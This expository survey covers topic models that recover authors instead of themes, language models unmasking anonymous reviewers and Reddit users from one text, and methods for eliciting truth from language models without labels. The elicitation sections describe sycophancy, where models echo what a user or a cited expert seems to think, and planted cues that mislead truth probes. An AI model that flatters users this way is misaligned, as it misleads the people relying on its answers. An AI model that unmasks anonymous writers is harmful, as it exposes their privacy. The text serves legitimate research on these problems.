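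A topic of this kind does little harm by itself, since nobody would mistake "g9v" for a subject, but it uses up one of the model's topics. If a user named the topic after the newsgroup, for example "Windows software", the feature would be near zero on nearly every discussion of Windows software.

Glitch tokens such as " davidjl" are comparable leftovers in the vocabularies of language models. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, so cleaning the training text afterwards does not shorten the list. OpenAI has not published enough about its data to establish whether it filtered out the posts containing the name " davidjl" or trained on other sources.

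### One identity in several places

Removing a person's signature leaves other text that identifies them. Schneider's name was in the headers of his own posts and in the lines introducing quotations in other people's replies. Those replies contained his sentences too, with his choice of words. Members of a group also address and discuss each other by name in the middle of paragraphs, where a rule that checks only the beginnings of lines will miss the name.

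Traces of this kind appear in the ktrain topics, which come from posts that had been through all three filters. One topic combines "hell", "humans" and "eternal" with the names "frank", "kent" and "gerard". Another begins with "stuff" and "deleted", presumably from the note "[stuff deleted]" that people left where they had shortened a quotation. The quotation filter removes the quoted lines around such a note but not the note itself. Each topic has only six posts, so they show that the traces survive, not that they dominate the model. In the BERTopic model, larger topics mix subjects with the names and addresses of the people who argued about them. One begins with "moral", "morality", "keith", "livesey" and "caltech".

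An analyst could add the known names to a list of words to delete. This works for "livesey", but deleting "keith" or "frank" from every post also removes those names from posts about a baseball player or a historical figure. The list must also be complete, including employers, towns and nicknames, since any of these may identify a single member.

### Clean prose still identifies its writer

Even a perfect filter would leave the writer's own sentences, which can help identify the writer. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) surveys research on recognising authors by their prose. In one of the larger experiments, a program had to pick the author of a text from 100,000 bloggers, and it was right about one time in five.

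Wang cautions that results like this do not separate the author from the circumstances of writing. In one controlled study, swapping the training and test domains cut the accuracy of a classifier based on three-character sequences from 100% to 44.6%. On a benchmark designed to compare texts across topics, a model that used only content words scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That model had no access to style in the usual sense, so it must have relied on subject matter.

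The large language models of 2026 have made this problem much worse. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, tools, list of candidates or writing samples. The 18,677 texts were peer reviews for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, other private reviews, public journal reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used texts whose authorship had never been public or that appeared after the models' training data ended.

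Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on every kind of text. It named the writer of 55% of the 15,136 ICML reviews, which came from 3,342 reviewers, and the username behind 31% of the Reddit comments. Accuracy on Reddit rose from 2% for people who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts there. The weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named only 5% of the ICML reviewers.

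In 106 of the 1,559 public reviews, reviewers cited their own papers, which gave an obvious clue to their identity. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those reviews and in 17% of the others. It would probably have named more reviewers in the second group if AI had not written many of the public reviews. Deleting self-citations would therefore make a reviewer harder to identify, but would not make the review anonymous.

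Desai and colleagues tested how much of the identification depends on subject matter. For 34 recent papers on language technology, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for two researchers working on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases with keywords and in 53% with the title and abstract. When the model was given the full text and asked to name an author, it was right 76% of the time. The researchers conclude that topic alone is not enough to identify an author. However, the gain from abstract to full text cannot all be credited to style, because a full paper also contains much more detail about methods, data and earlier work.

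Paraphrasing shows more clearly how much wording contributes. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. On the private reviews, accuracy for two models fell from about 41% to about 15%, so most of their correct answers had depended on wording. On stories, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%. The answers that stayed correct after paraphrasing may rest on content, or on habits of style that the rewriting failed to remove. In its explanation for a story by Joyce Carol Oates, Claude Fable 5.2 called the combination of syntax and subject matter decisive, and no filter could remove either without damaging the story.

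The experiment concerns very large models that already have information about the writers. Claude Fable 5.2 named 76% of the ICML reviewers it had rated most familiar from their names alone, and none of those it had rated completely unfamiliar. A model trained only on 20 Newsgroups has no such outside information, but the collection contains many posts by its most active members. The model also doesn't need to name anyone, because it can form a feature that follows one member just by finding words that keep occurring together. A topic model counts words and ignores their order, so it cannot learn Oates's sentence fragments. It can learn a writer's favourite words and subjects, and in alt.atheism both came from the same few people.

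## Topic models that recover authors instead of themes

Tidier collections than the newsgroup data also produce topics like the one that mixed "moral" with "keith" and "livesey". In *Authorless Topic Models*, Thompson and Mimno (2018) audited topic models of two such collections, one of 1,206 science fiction novels by 245 authors and one of about 52,000 opinions from the supreme courts of the 50 US states. A character name like "Lessa" can identify a novel's author as well as an email address could, even though novels have no signatures or quoted replies. For the opinions, Thompson and Mimno treated each court as an author.

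A scholar who maps the themes of a genre wants topics that connect different authors. Most earlier work on topic models with known authors or dates had tried to tie topics more closely to that information, but Thompson and Mimno wanted topics to depend on it less.

### Why bursty words look like topics

A word is bursty if it is rare in the collection but frequent where it occurs. Doyle and Elkan, in *Accounting for Burstiness in Topic Models* (2009), call burstiness a fundamental property of language. Standard topic models do not capture it because they treat each word in a document as a separate draw from the document's mixture of topics.

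Suppose a name makes up one word in 100,000 across a collection. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel would contain it once on average, and the chance of ten or more appearances would be about one in nine million. A novel whose heroine has that name uses it hundreds of times. As with the encoded pictures in the newsgroup posts, the model fits the text much better if it has a topic that makes the name highly probable. The names of the heroine's friends, ship and home planet follow the same pattern, so they end up in the same topic.

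In word counts, this group of names looks like an ideal theme because the names occur together in some books and hardly ever in others. Words about sailing do this too, but "sail" and "harbour" appear separately often enough to make the pattern weaker.

The usual quality score favours the names as well. Topic coherence takes pairs of a topic's leading words and adds up

log [ D(w, w′) / D(w) ],

where D counts the documents that contain a word or a pair of words, and a small constant keeps the logarithm finite. Two names that appear in the same 40 documents and nowhere else contribute log(40/40) = 0, the best possible value. If 400 documents contain "sail" and only 200 of them also contain "harbour", the pair contributes log(1/2), or about −0.69. Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, warned that such scores may even improve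 when a topic does no more than reproduce one document, since most documents are coherent.

Doyle and Elkan built a topic model that allows for bursts of a word within a document. This would probably not be enough for a series of novels, because the same names recur across the books as well as within each one.

### Three measures of an author's hold on a topic

Thompson and Mimno's measures use the model's assignment of each word occurrence, or token, to a topic. Author entropy describes how widely a topic's tokens are spread over authors:

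H(k) = −Σₐ p(a | k) · log₂ p(a | k),

where p(a | k) is the share of topic k's tokens that come from author a. The entropy is 0 if one author wrote them all. It is 3 if eight authors contributed equally, and reaches its maximum of 7.94 if all 245 did.

A high entropy does not guarantee that the authors have anything in common. The other two measures therefore compare word distributions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

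JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w)/M(w)].

The divergence between two word distributions P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. One measure is the divergence between a topic's word distribution and the distribution that remains after removing the topic's main author. The other is the divergence between the topic's distribution and a version that weights every author equally, however much each contributed.

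Removing one author may be too weak a test when two authors set their books in the same imaginary world. In a hypothetical topic, two such authors contribute 40% each, all in words peculiar to that world, and 20 other authors contribute 1% each, all in the same ordinary words. Removing one of the two leaves the other's words in the topic, so the divergence is only 0.02. Weighting all 22 authors equally raises the ordinary words from 20% of the topic to 91%, and the divergence is 0.41.

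On a conference poster, Thompson and Mimno reduced the measures to two questions: whether a topic has many authors, and whether those authors use similar words. Four topics from the untreated science fiction models cover all four combinations of answers.

| Topic | Leading words | Many authors? | Similar words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University (A in the paper) | school, professor, work, university | Yes | Yes |
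| Names (C) | jack, emma, malenfant, trip, janet | Yes | No |
| Night | old, night, yes, cried, town | No | Yes |
| Dragons (G) | f'lar, lessa, weyr, robinton | No | No |

The names topic passes the author entropy test although it has no theme. Malenfant is a Stephen Baxter character, and Janet probably comes from Joanna Russ's *The Female Man*, which also features Jeannine, another of the topic's leading words. Removing the main author would remove only that author's characters. The dragon topic consists of names and invented terms from Anne McCaffrey's Pern novels. It fails the entropy test and has no theme either.

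Another topic, E in the paper, comes mainly from Isaac Asimov's writing and overlaps with the subject of robots. Author entropy measures this concentration, but it can't show whether the topic follows his characters or a subject he wrote about more than anyone else. If other writers' passages in such a topic use much the same words as his, removing his passages will change the topic little, and it may still be useful as a theme.

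### How many topics follow their source

Thompson and Mimno report that 30 to 50% of topics in the two collections were strongly linked to their source, but their detailed results for the science fiction models give a share of over half. The share stayed high whatever the number of topics.

Topics learned from court opinions can reflect local vocabulary and citations. One topic combined "oklahoma", "tenn", "kan" and "indiana" with "s.w" and "n.e", which are abbreviations for regional series of law reports. Another began "school wyo miss wyoming mississippi". An analyst could easily name this second topic "education", but it would overstate how often courts in Wyoming and Mississippi dealt with schools.

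Extra topics can help isolate a simpler artefact. Schofield, Thompson and Mimno put the first 100 words of "Lorem ipsum", the Latin-like filler text that printers use, in front of some news articles. With the filler in 1% of the articles, no topic contained the words "lorem" and "ipsum" in models with 5 or 10 topics, and exactly one did in models with 80 or more. With the filler in 10% of the articles, an average of one topic contained them in small models and three did in a model with 320 topics. In both cases the filler stayed in a few topics that a user could recognise and ignore. The separation was less clean when the planted text was an ordinary news article, because its words also occurred in the other articles.

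Schofield and colleagues recommend training with slightly more topics than needed and checking whether repeated text stays in one or two of them. This works when the repeated texts are few and have distinctive words. The science fiction collection has 245 authors, each with a distinct vocabulary, and many wrote several books with different casts, so extra topics may pick up more casts. Thompson and Mimno concede that a model with 1,000 topics might also find themes that one with 250 misses, but it would be much larger, and its topics could still contain character names.

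### Thinning out an author's favourite words

Names can be deleted, but some other words that identify an author also carry content. Frank Herbert often writes about deserts, and Asimov about robots. Deleting "desert" from Herbert's novels would hide a theme he shares with other writers. Thompson and Mimno instead reduce an author's use of such a word to a level that is high but not extraordinary for the collection.

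For each word, they fit a gamma distribution to its frequencies across authors. This is a bell-like or steadily falling curve over positive numbers, with a long right tail. If the frequencies have mean m and variance s², the fitted curve has shape m²/s² and scale s²/m. The user chooses a small probability t, and the cutoff f* is the frequency that the curve exceeds with probability t. If an author's frequency f is above the cutoff, the procedure deletes each occurrence in that author's work with probability

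1 − f*/f.

On average, the author's frequency then falls to f*. The word stays untouched in the work of every author below the cutoff.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors use "desert" 100 times per million words on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The shape is then 1 and the scale 100, and the chance that an author's frequency exceeds f is exp(−f/100). For t = 0.05, the cutoff is −100 × ln 0.05, or about 300. If Herbert uses the word 1,500 times per million, each occurrence is deleted with probability 1 − 300/1,500 = 0.8. About 300 per million remain, which is still three times the average. An author who uses it 200 times per million is below the cutoff and loses none.

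A character's name is removed more often. If one author in 245 uses it and the fit includes zeros for the other 244, the cutoff at t = 0.05 is close to zero, so nearly every occurrence is removed.

At t = 0.001, the cutoff for "desert" rises to about 691, and Herbert would keep almost half of his uses of the word. In the experiments, this setting gave almost the same results as no thinning, while values of 0.05 and above worked very well. Repeating the procedure is a bad idea because the thinned frequencies have a lower mean and variance, so a new fit gives a lower cutoff and the next round deletes more. Thompson and Mimno call this a "race to the bottom" and fit each curve only once.

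### Removal before and after training

Thompson and Mimno trained ten models for each setting, with 250 topics for the novels and 50 for the opinions. Among the simpler treatments they also tested, removing every word used by only a few authors had little effect. This removes "f'lar" but leaves "jack" and "emma", which many authors use for different people.

Deleting a word completely from the work of any author above the cutoff reduced the link between topics and authors, but it removed more text than thinning. In the court opinions, the two most aggressive versions of deletion also lowered coherence, while thinning maintained it. In the novels, thinning raised coherence at every setting except t = 0.001.

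Removing proper nouns would not have been enough either. They make up 10% of the tokens in the novels, and thinning removed a large share of them, but it also removed many common nouns, verbs and adjectives. In McCaffrey's books, for example, a "hold" is a fortified settlement, and dragons teleport by going "between". Software that tags names would leave both words in place.

The timing of the removal mattered. For comparison, Thompson and Mimno took models trained on the untouched novels and deleted the same tokens that thinning would have removed before training. This changed the topics' word lists but hardly changed their link with authors. More than 20% of the topics were still dominated by a single author, and in the worst topic one author had written 96.4% of the remaining tokens.

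This looks at odds with *Pulling Out the Stops* (Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, 2017), which found little reason to remove words before training. The study concerned stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of" that reveal little about a text's subject. The researchers trained models on *New York Times* articles and US presidents' State of the Union addresses, and removed 524 stopwords, which made up 40 to 50% of the text, either before or after training. In one test, a classifier had to find the main topic of each *Times* article from the leading words of 50 topics. Its accuracy was 47.1% with stopwords left in, 69.4% when they were removed before training and 69.9% when they were removed afterwards. The models also fitted unseen articles about equally well either way.

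The two results are compatible because the words have different roles in training. "The" occurs in every article, so it gives little information about which articles belong together. "Lessa" occurs in only a few books and draws their other words, such as "hold" and "between", into one topic. Deleting "Lessa" after training leaves those words in the topic. Schofield and colleagues advise removing unwanted words after training, which is sound for words that are just common. Removing an author's characteristic words this way cleans up the word list, but the topic still follows the author. That may be worse than doing nothing, because readers could at least have recognised the problem from the character names.

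### What the thinned models learned

To see which topics survived, Thompson and Mimno matched topics between models by the divergence of their word distributions. They also measured each topic's stability, defined as 1 minus its average divergence from its closest match in nine other training runs. The most stable topics had either very many authors or very few. The least stable topics had a moderate number of authors and tended to combine unrelated material. The names topic, for example, had a stability of only 0.39.

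Thinning preserved most of the good topics. More than 95% of the stable topics with many authors had a counterpart in the thinned models at a divergence below 0.5. The university topic had one at 0.23, and two other new topics covered its side themes of teaching children and scientific research. The names topic had no close counterpart, as its nearest match was at a divergence of 0.87.

Half of the topics in the thinned models had a divergence above 0.7 from every topic in the untreated ones. Some were still lists of names, but others were themes that the untreated models had missed. One was about magic and began "magic ghost demon evil witch", although "witch" had not been among the 20 leading words of any untreated topic. Another was about language. Its most prominent books were Samuel R. Delany's *Babel-17*, Suzette Haden Elgin's *Native Tongue* and Ursula K. Le Guin's *Changing Planes*,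 which all make language a major part of the plot. Heinlein, Silverberg and Anderson contributed the most text to this topic, but they are among the most prolific authors in the collection.

Thinning did not separate every topic from its author. McCaffrey's topic lost its dragons and names, but its leading words became "lord hold between master queen", and 64.1% of its tokens came from her. Thinning also produced a topic about robots that spans Asimov, Silverberg, Lem, Simak and Dick. This topic was surprisingly small for a collection with so many robot novels, because there was a separate topic in which Asimov had ten times as many tokens as the next author. The leading words of that separate topic include "human", "being", "law", "must", "may" and "robot", presumably because his characters often discuss his Three Laws of Robotics. Only "robot" is unusual among these words, so a procedure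 that looks at one word at a time has difficulty detecting the combination. A scholar who used only the general robot topic to measure interest in robots would underestimate Asimov's interest.

The evidence for thinning is mostly numerical. Thompson and Mimno inspected the new topics to check whether they were useful, but did not have readers compare models. Thinning also requires an author label for each document, so it cannot correct for a source that nobody has recorded.

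### When the source is wanted

Thompson and Mimno regard a topic's author-specificity as separate from its quality. A topic full of character names is coherent and could help someone find all the books in a series. *Authorless Topic Models* treats such topics as a fault only for users looking for themes.

Some analysts do want topics to identify authors. *The Federalist Papers* are political essays from 1787 and 1788 by Hamilton, Madison and Jay, and the authorship of several is disputed. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) describes topic models of these essays with different vocabularies, and the choice of vocabulary strongly affected what the topics could represent. One model used 145 words selected to capture style. Models that kept words related to the subject were easier to interpret and reflected, for example, Jay's concern with foreign policy.

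A worked example for the software package tmfast, in the CRAN archive, tests whether topics can recover ten novelists from 306 works. To reveal authors, it uses a vocabulary of words that are distinctive of particular works. This favours names such as "kipps" and "scrooge", but also "\_for\_" and "\_added", where underscores from the digital edition have stuck to ordinary words. At first, the ten topics did not clearly correspond to authors. After a step that exaggerates the differences between topic shares, Alcott and Austen each had a distinctive topic, but three of the four Dickens topics each followed a single novel. Another topic grouped Charlotte Brontë with Mary Shelley because both use French, and its leading words included "footnote" and "sidenote".

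Author names can also help a topic model identify subjects. In *Tethering Broken Themes*, Nagda, Ostheimer and Fellenz (2024) added them to the training of a neural topic model, which uses a neural network to infer each document's mixture of topics. They tested it on research papers and measured purity, the share of papers whose field is the most common one in their topic. Purity rose from 0.862 without extra information to 0.889 with authors and 0.951 with authors and field labels. Researchers tend to write about a few subjects, so in this collection the author is a good clue to the subject. Nagda and colleagues expect problems when an author suddenly switches to an unrelated subject.

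The older problem also persists in newer methods. Their model without labels, trained on 20 Newsgroups, produced a topic with the leading words "thanks", "host", "writes" and "nntp", along with the names "tony" and "theodore".

Author entropy only requires counting, so it can be applied to other models and other kinds of source. Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, clustered the words of 100,000 Amazon reviews by their embeddings from the language model BERT, which take the surrounding text into account. They calculated how evenly each of the 500 clusters was spread over reviews of books, electronics, films and music. The most evenly spread clusters contained words such as "because" and "since", or "can" and "able". High entropy therefore rules out dependence on one source, but it does not show that a cluster represents a theme.

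Whole-text embeddings may also group documents by author. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compares texts by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Each writer's texts lie close together although their topics vary, which may reflect the writer's style. The distances between writers are harder to interpret because the writers differ in both topic and style. An embedding has no individual words to remove, so attempts to erase an author's influence from it have to change its numbers.

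## Experiments that plant a distracting cue in questions to language models

Thompson and Mimno could only examine the cues that novelists and judges had happened to leave. Researchers who work on language models have planted their own cues, mostly while looking for a feature that represents whether a statement is true. A model's written answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it, because the model may repeat a common misconception or agree with what the user seems to think. A probe trained on the model's internal activity could help, but its labels would record what people believe, so it may learn their mistakes. Several methods therefore search for truth without labels.

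### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt published the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the data doesn't label which is which. The researchers run both texts through the language model and record the activity of one layer at the last token, written φ(x⁺) for the "yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "no" text.

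The most obvious difference between the two is the word at the end. To remove it, CCS normalises the two groups separately. It subtracts the mean of all "yes" texts from each "yes" text and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same for the "no" texts. On the normalised activity it trains a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

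The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, without which a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss. The probe's answer is yes if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) exceeds 0.5. Training cannot determine which side of the probe means "true", so in tests researchers use labels to pick the side with the higher accuracy.

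Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. Let h(q) be 1 if question q mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency loss is then

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0,

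and the confidence loss is also zero, because one of the two outputs is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers report only whether the question mentions an animal.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It starts with any trained probe and any property, and subtracts both of the probe's outputs from 1 wherever its answer differs from the property. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that rewards both equally, so it stays at 0.01. A probe can therefore track any property instead of truth without a higher loss.

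Like the general theorems on disentanglement, these proofs concern what the objective permits. A linear probe may be unable to represent a given property, or training may not find it, so experiments have to show which properties the probes learn.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

The main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews from the website IMDb. Each review appeared in a pair of texts, followed in one by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" and in the other by a statement that it was "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of the texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random start. They also tried two simpler methods on the differences between the texts of each pair, taking the first principal component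 and sorting the differences into two clusters with k-means.

Without the extra words "Banana" and "Shed", all three methods identified sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment was at chance (50%). The two simpler methods instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still identified sentiment well, so the information about sentiment remained readable.

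Real data rarely contain random words like "Banana", so the next experiment used a more realistic cue, an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened with a single mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and the smaller T5-11B, but only after several repetitions in T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

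The word "positive" or "negative" occurs once in Alice's opinion and once at the end of the text, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may register only whether the two words match. This explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes had found the beliefs of a simulated person.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text. The model had to choose the topic of an encyclopaedia entry from two options. Worked examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gave the wrong answer when the entry was about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods stayed accurate. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect. None of their probes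 on Mistral-7B followed Alice's implied opinion, perhaps because the model is a tenth of Chinchilla's size.

The methods did not always learn the random words. On the encyclopaedia entries, the topic was more prominent in Chinchilla's activity than "Banana" or "Shed", and the simpler methods found the topic. The random words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, although some of its CCS probes still learned them.

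Prompt wording that isn't meant to distract can also change the result. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge statements from CommonClaim, a dataset that deliberately includes many trick statements. The first principal component identified true statements with an accuracy of 0.66 under a plain prompt and 0.79 when the prompt also asked for a literal reading and careful research. A probe trained with labels scored 0.81 under both prompts, so the longer prompt made the truth more prominent relative to other features without making it much easier to read.

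### Why a cue survives normalisation

"Banana" is in both texts of a pair, so it might seem that comparing the two would cancel it. A small example shows how it gets through. Describe each text by three numbers. The first is 1 if the statement ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative". The second is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The third is the product of the other two, so it represents their combination. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the "positive" texts, (1, 0, 0), from those texts and the mean of the "negative" texts, (−1, 0, 0), from the others. (Dividing by the standard deviation would change the scale but not the pattern.)

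| End of text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The marker is gone because it was constant within each group. Subtracting the second text of each pair from the first now gives (0, 0, 2) for the "Banana" pair and (0, 0, −2) for the "Shed" pair. The extra word cancels, but its combination with the marker does not. A probe that uses the third number gives opposite, confident outputs within each pair, and its answers separate "Banana" from "Shed". This is the probe in the first theorem, where h(q) indicates the extra word.

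Truth is also a combination of this kind, because the statement "the sentiment is positive" is true only if its last word matches the sentiment of the review. A normalisation that removed every combination with the marker would therefore remove truth as well.

The explanation requires that language models really do represent such combinations along directions of their own. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the "Banana" experiment, claimed that they generally do, even without an obvious use for the combination. Sam Marks thought this absurd and ran experiments to refute it. His forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) reports that Shah was right. (XOR is the logical operation that corresponds to the product in the example.)

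Among the combinations that survive, CCS tends to favour the strongest, much as principal component analysis does. Laurito and colleagues show why. Let X and Y be the values of the two normalised texts of a pair along some direction. Both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E denotes the average. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss. In line with this, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the first principal component agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The consistency condition seems to contribute little beyond what the pairs already provide.

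### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing the cue by normalising similar pairs together. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two texts of each pair and groups the averages with a clustering algorithm. In the example, the averages are (0, 1, 0) for "Banana" and (0, −1, 0) for "Shed", so the two kinds of pair fall into separate clusters. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has the value 1 for the combination, so subtracting the cluster's mean reduces it to 0. Subtracting the mean does not remove truth, because the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews and the value for truth therefore varies among the "positive" texts.

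The table gives the average accuracy on sentiment for Mistral-7B when the cue was present during training. A probe trained with labels scored 0.94 when the cue was the random words and 0.85 when it was Alice's opinion.

| Planted cue | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
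| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With the random words, the method closed more than half of the gap to the labelled probe. The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. Most CCS probes with ordinary normalisation were near chance on sentiment, but only a few matched Alice's opinion, so it seems to have disrupted the search without becoming the feature they learned. Probes on other models matched her opinion more often, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On the small model Phi-2, cluster normalisation lowered the accuracy.

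Cluster normalisation can be applied without knowing what the cue is or how many groups it creates. However, the cue must be strong enough in the averages to form clusters, and the averages must contain no information about truth. Each cluster must also include examples with different correct answers. If every "Banana" review were positive, truth would be constant among the "positive" texts of that cluster, and normalisation would remove it along with the cue. This seriously limits the method on natural data, where artefacts often correlate with content. Cluster normalisation also made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording on CommonClaim, where there was no separate cue to remove.

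### When the wanted concept is salient

A different approach has come close to supervised training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a language model label a set of examples itself and then fine-tuned it on those labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I.

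The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from the rest. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true, and α sets the balance between these two terms. The search usually starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. A set of labels that follows a single concept the model has already learned should score well.

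The fine-tuned model judged solutions to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels and 67.0% for the best CCS probe. ICM also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for training on correct labels and 60% for human annotators. The writer's gender would be an artefact in a study of the blogs' topics, but here the model was prompted to identify it.

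Wen and colleagues also built a task that their algorithm could not solve. The algorithm had to pick the better of two poems, and the "correct" choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing. Nothing in the prompt or the poems revealed this preference, so no method without labels could have found it. They conclude that their algorithm can draw out a concept only if it is salient, meaning prominent in how the model represents the task.

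Some of this success came from the test conditions. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues replaced the search with a simpler loop that puts the model's own predictions into the next prompt as examples and corrects contradictions each time. For fine-tuning, this closed 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On one collection, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the batch was finished.

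They found that correct labels had leaked into another of the tests, TruthfulQA, where ICM had scored 90.9%. The rule against contradictions forced answers to the same question to share a predicted label if they shared a correct label. One obviously false answer could then determine the labels of the others. The arithmetic result does not depend on this rule, but all the collections had roughly balanced labels and no known cue more salient than the truth.

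### Sycophancy, punctuation and tense

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) set out to change those conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, the first principal component and the repeated-prompting method, a relative of ICM that needs less computation. They also tested "easy-to-hard" training, in which a probe learns from labels on a simple task, here comparing the size of two numbers, in the hope that it will work on a harder one. Random probes, prompts without examples and prompts with random labels provided a lower bound, and prompts and probes with correct labels provided an upper bound.

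For each GSM8K problem, the prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution and claimed that the first was more correct than the second. The researchers then planted one of three cues, each attached at random to one of the solutions:

- Sycophancy: the prompt mentions that a professor gave the same answer as the chosen solution.
- Punctuation: the chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
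- Tense: the chosen solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the professor was present. It stayed within 5 points of the original with the altered punctuation, and within 2 with the altered tense. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or the first principal component when the professor was present. It could have helped only if the pairs in which he backed the first solution had formed separate clusters from the others.

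Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same loss of accuracy that salience is meant to explain. Measuring how much of the model's activity varies with each cue would test the explanation independently.

The three results also don't establish that formatting is harmless and only meaningful distractors matter. "Banana" is meaningless in a film review, yet it overwhelmed the sentiment in Chinchilla. It was also the last word of the text, where the probes read the model's activity. The extra punctuation was inside one of the solutions, well before the end, and could affect the probes only if the model carried information about it forward. The professor's answer also came early in the prompt, but it bears on which solution is right, so a model trained to predict text is more likely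 to keep it available. The number of times a cue appears matters too, as the repetitions needed for T5-FLAN-XXL show. The professor's number also appears in one of the solutions, so this cue may work partly through matching numbers, like the repeated word in Alice's case.

Natural distractors also misled the methods. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all methods produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. On online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Both distractors concern meaning, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute poor results in a test on computer commands partly to a superficial property,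 answer length, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

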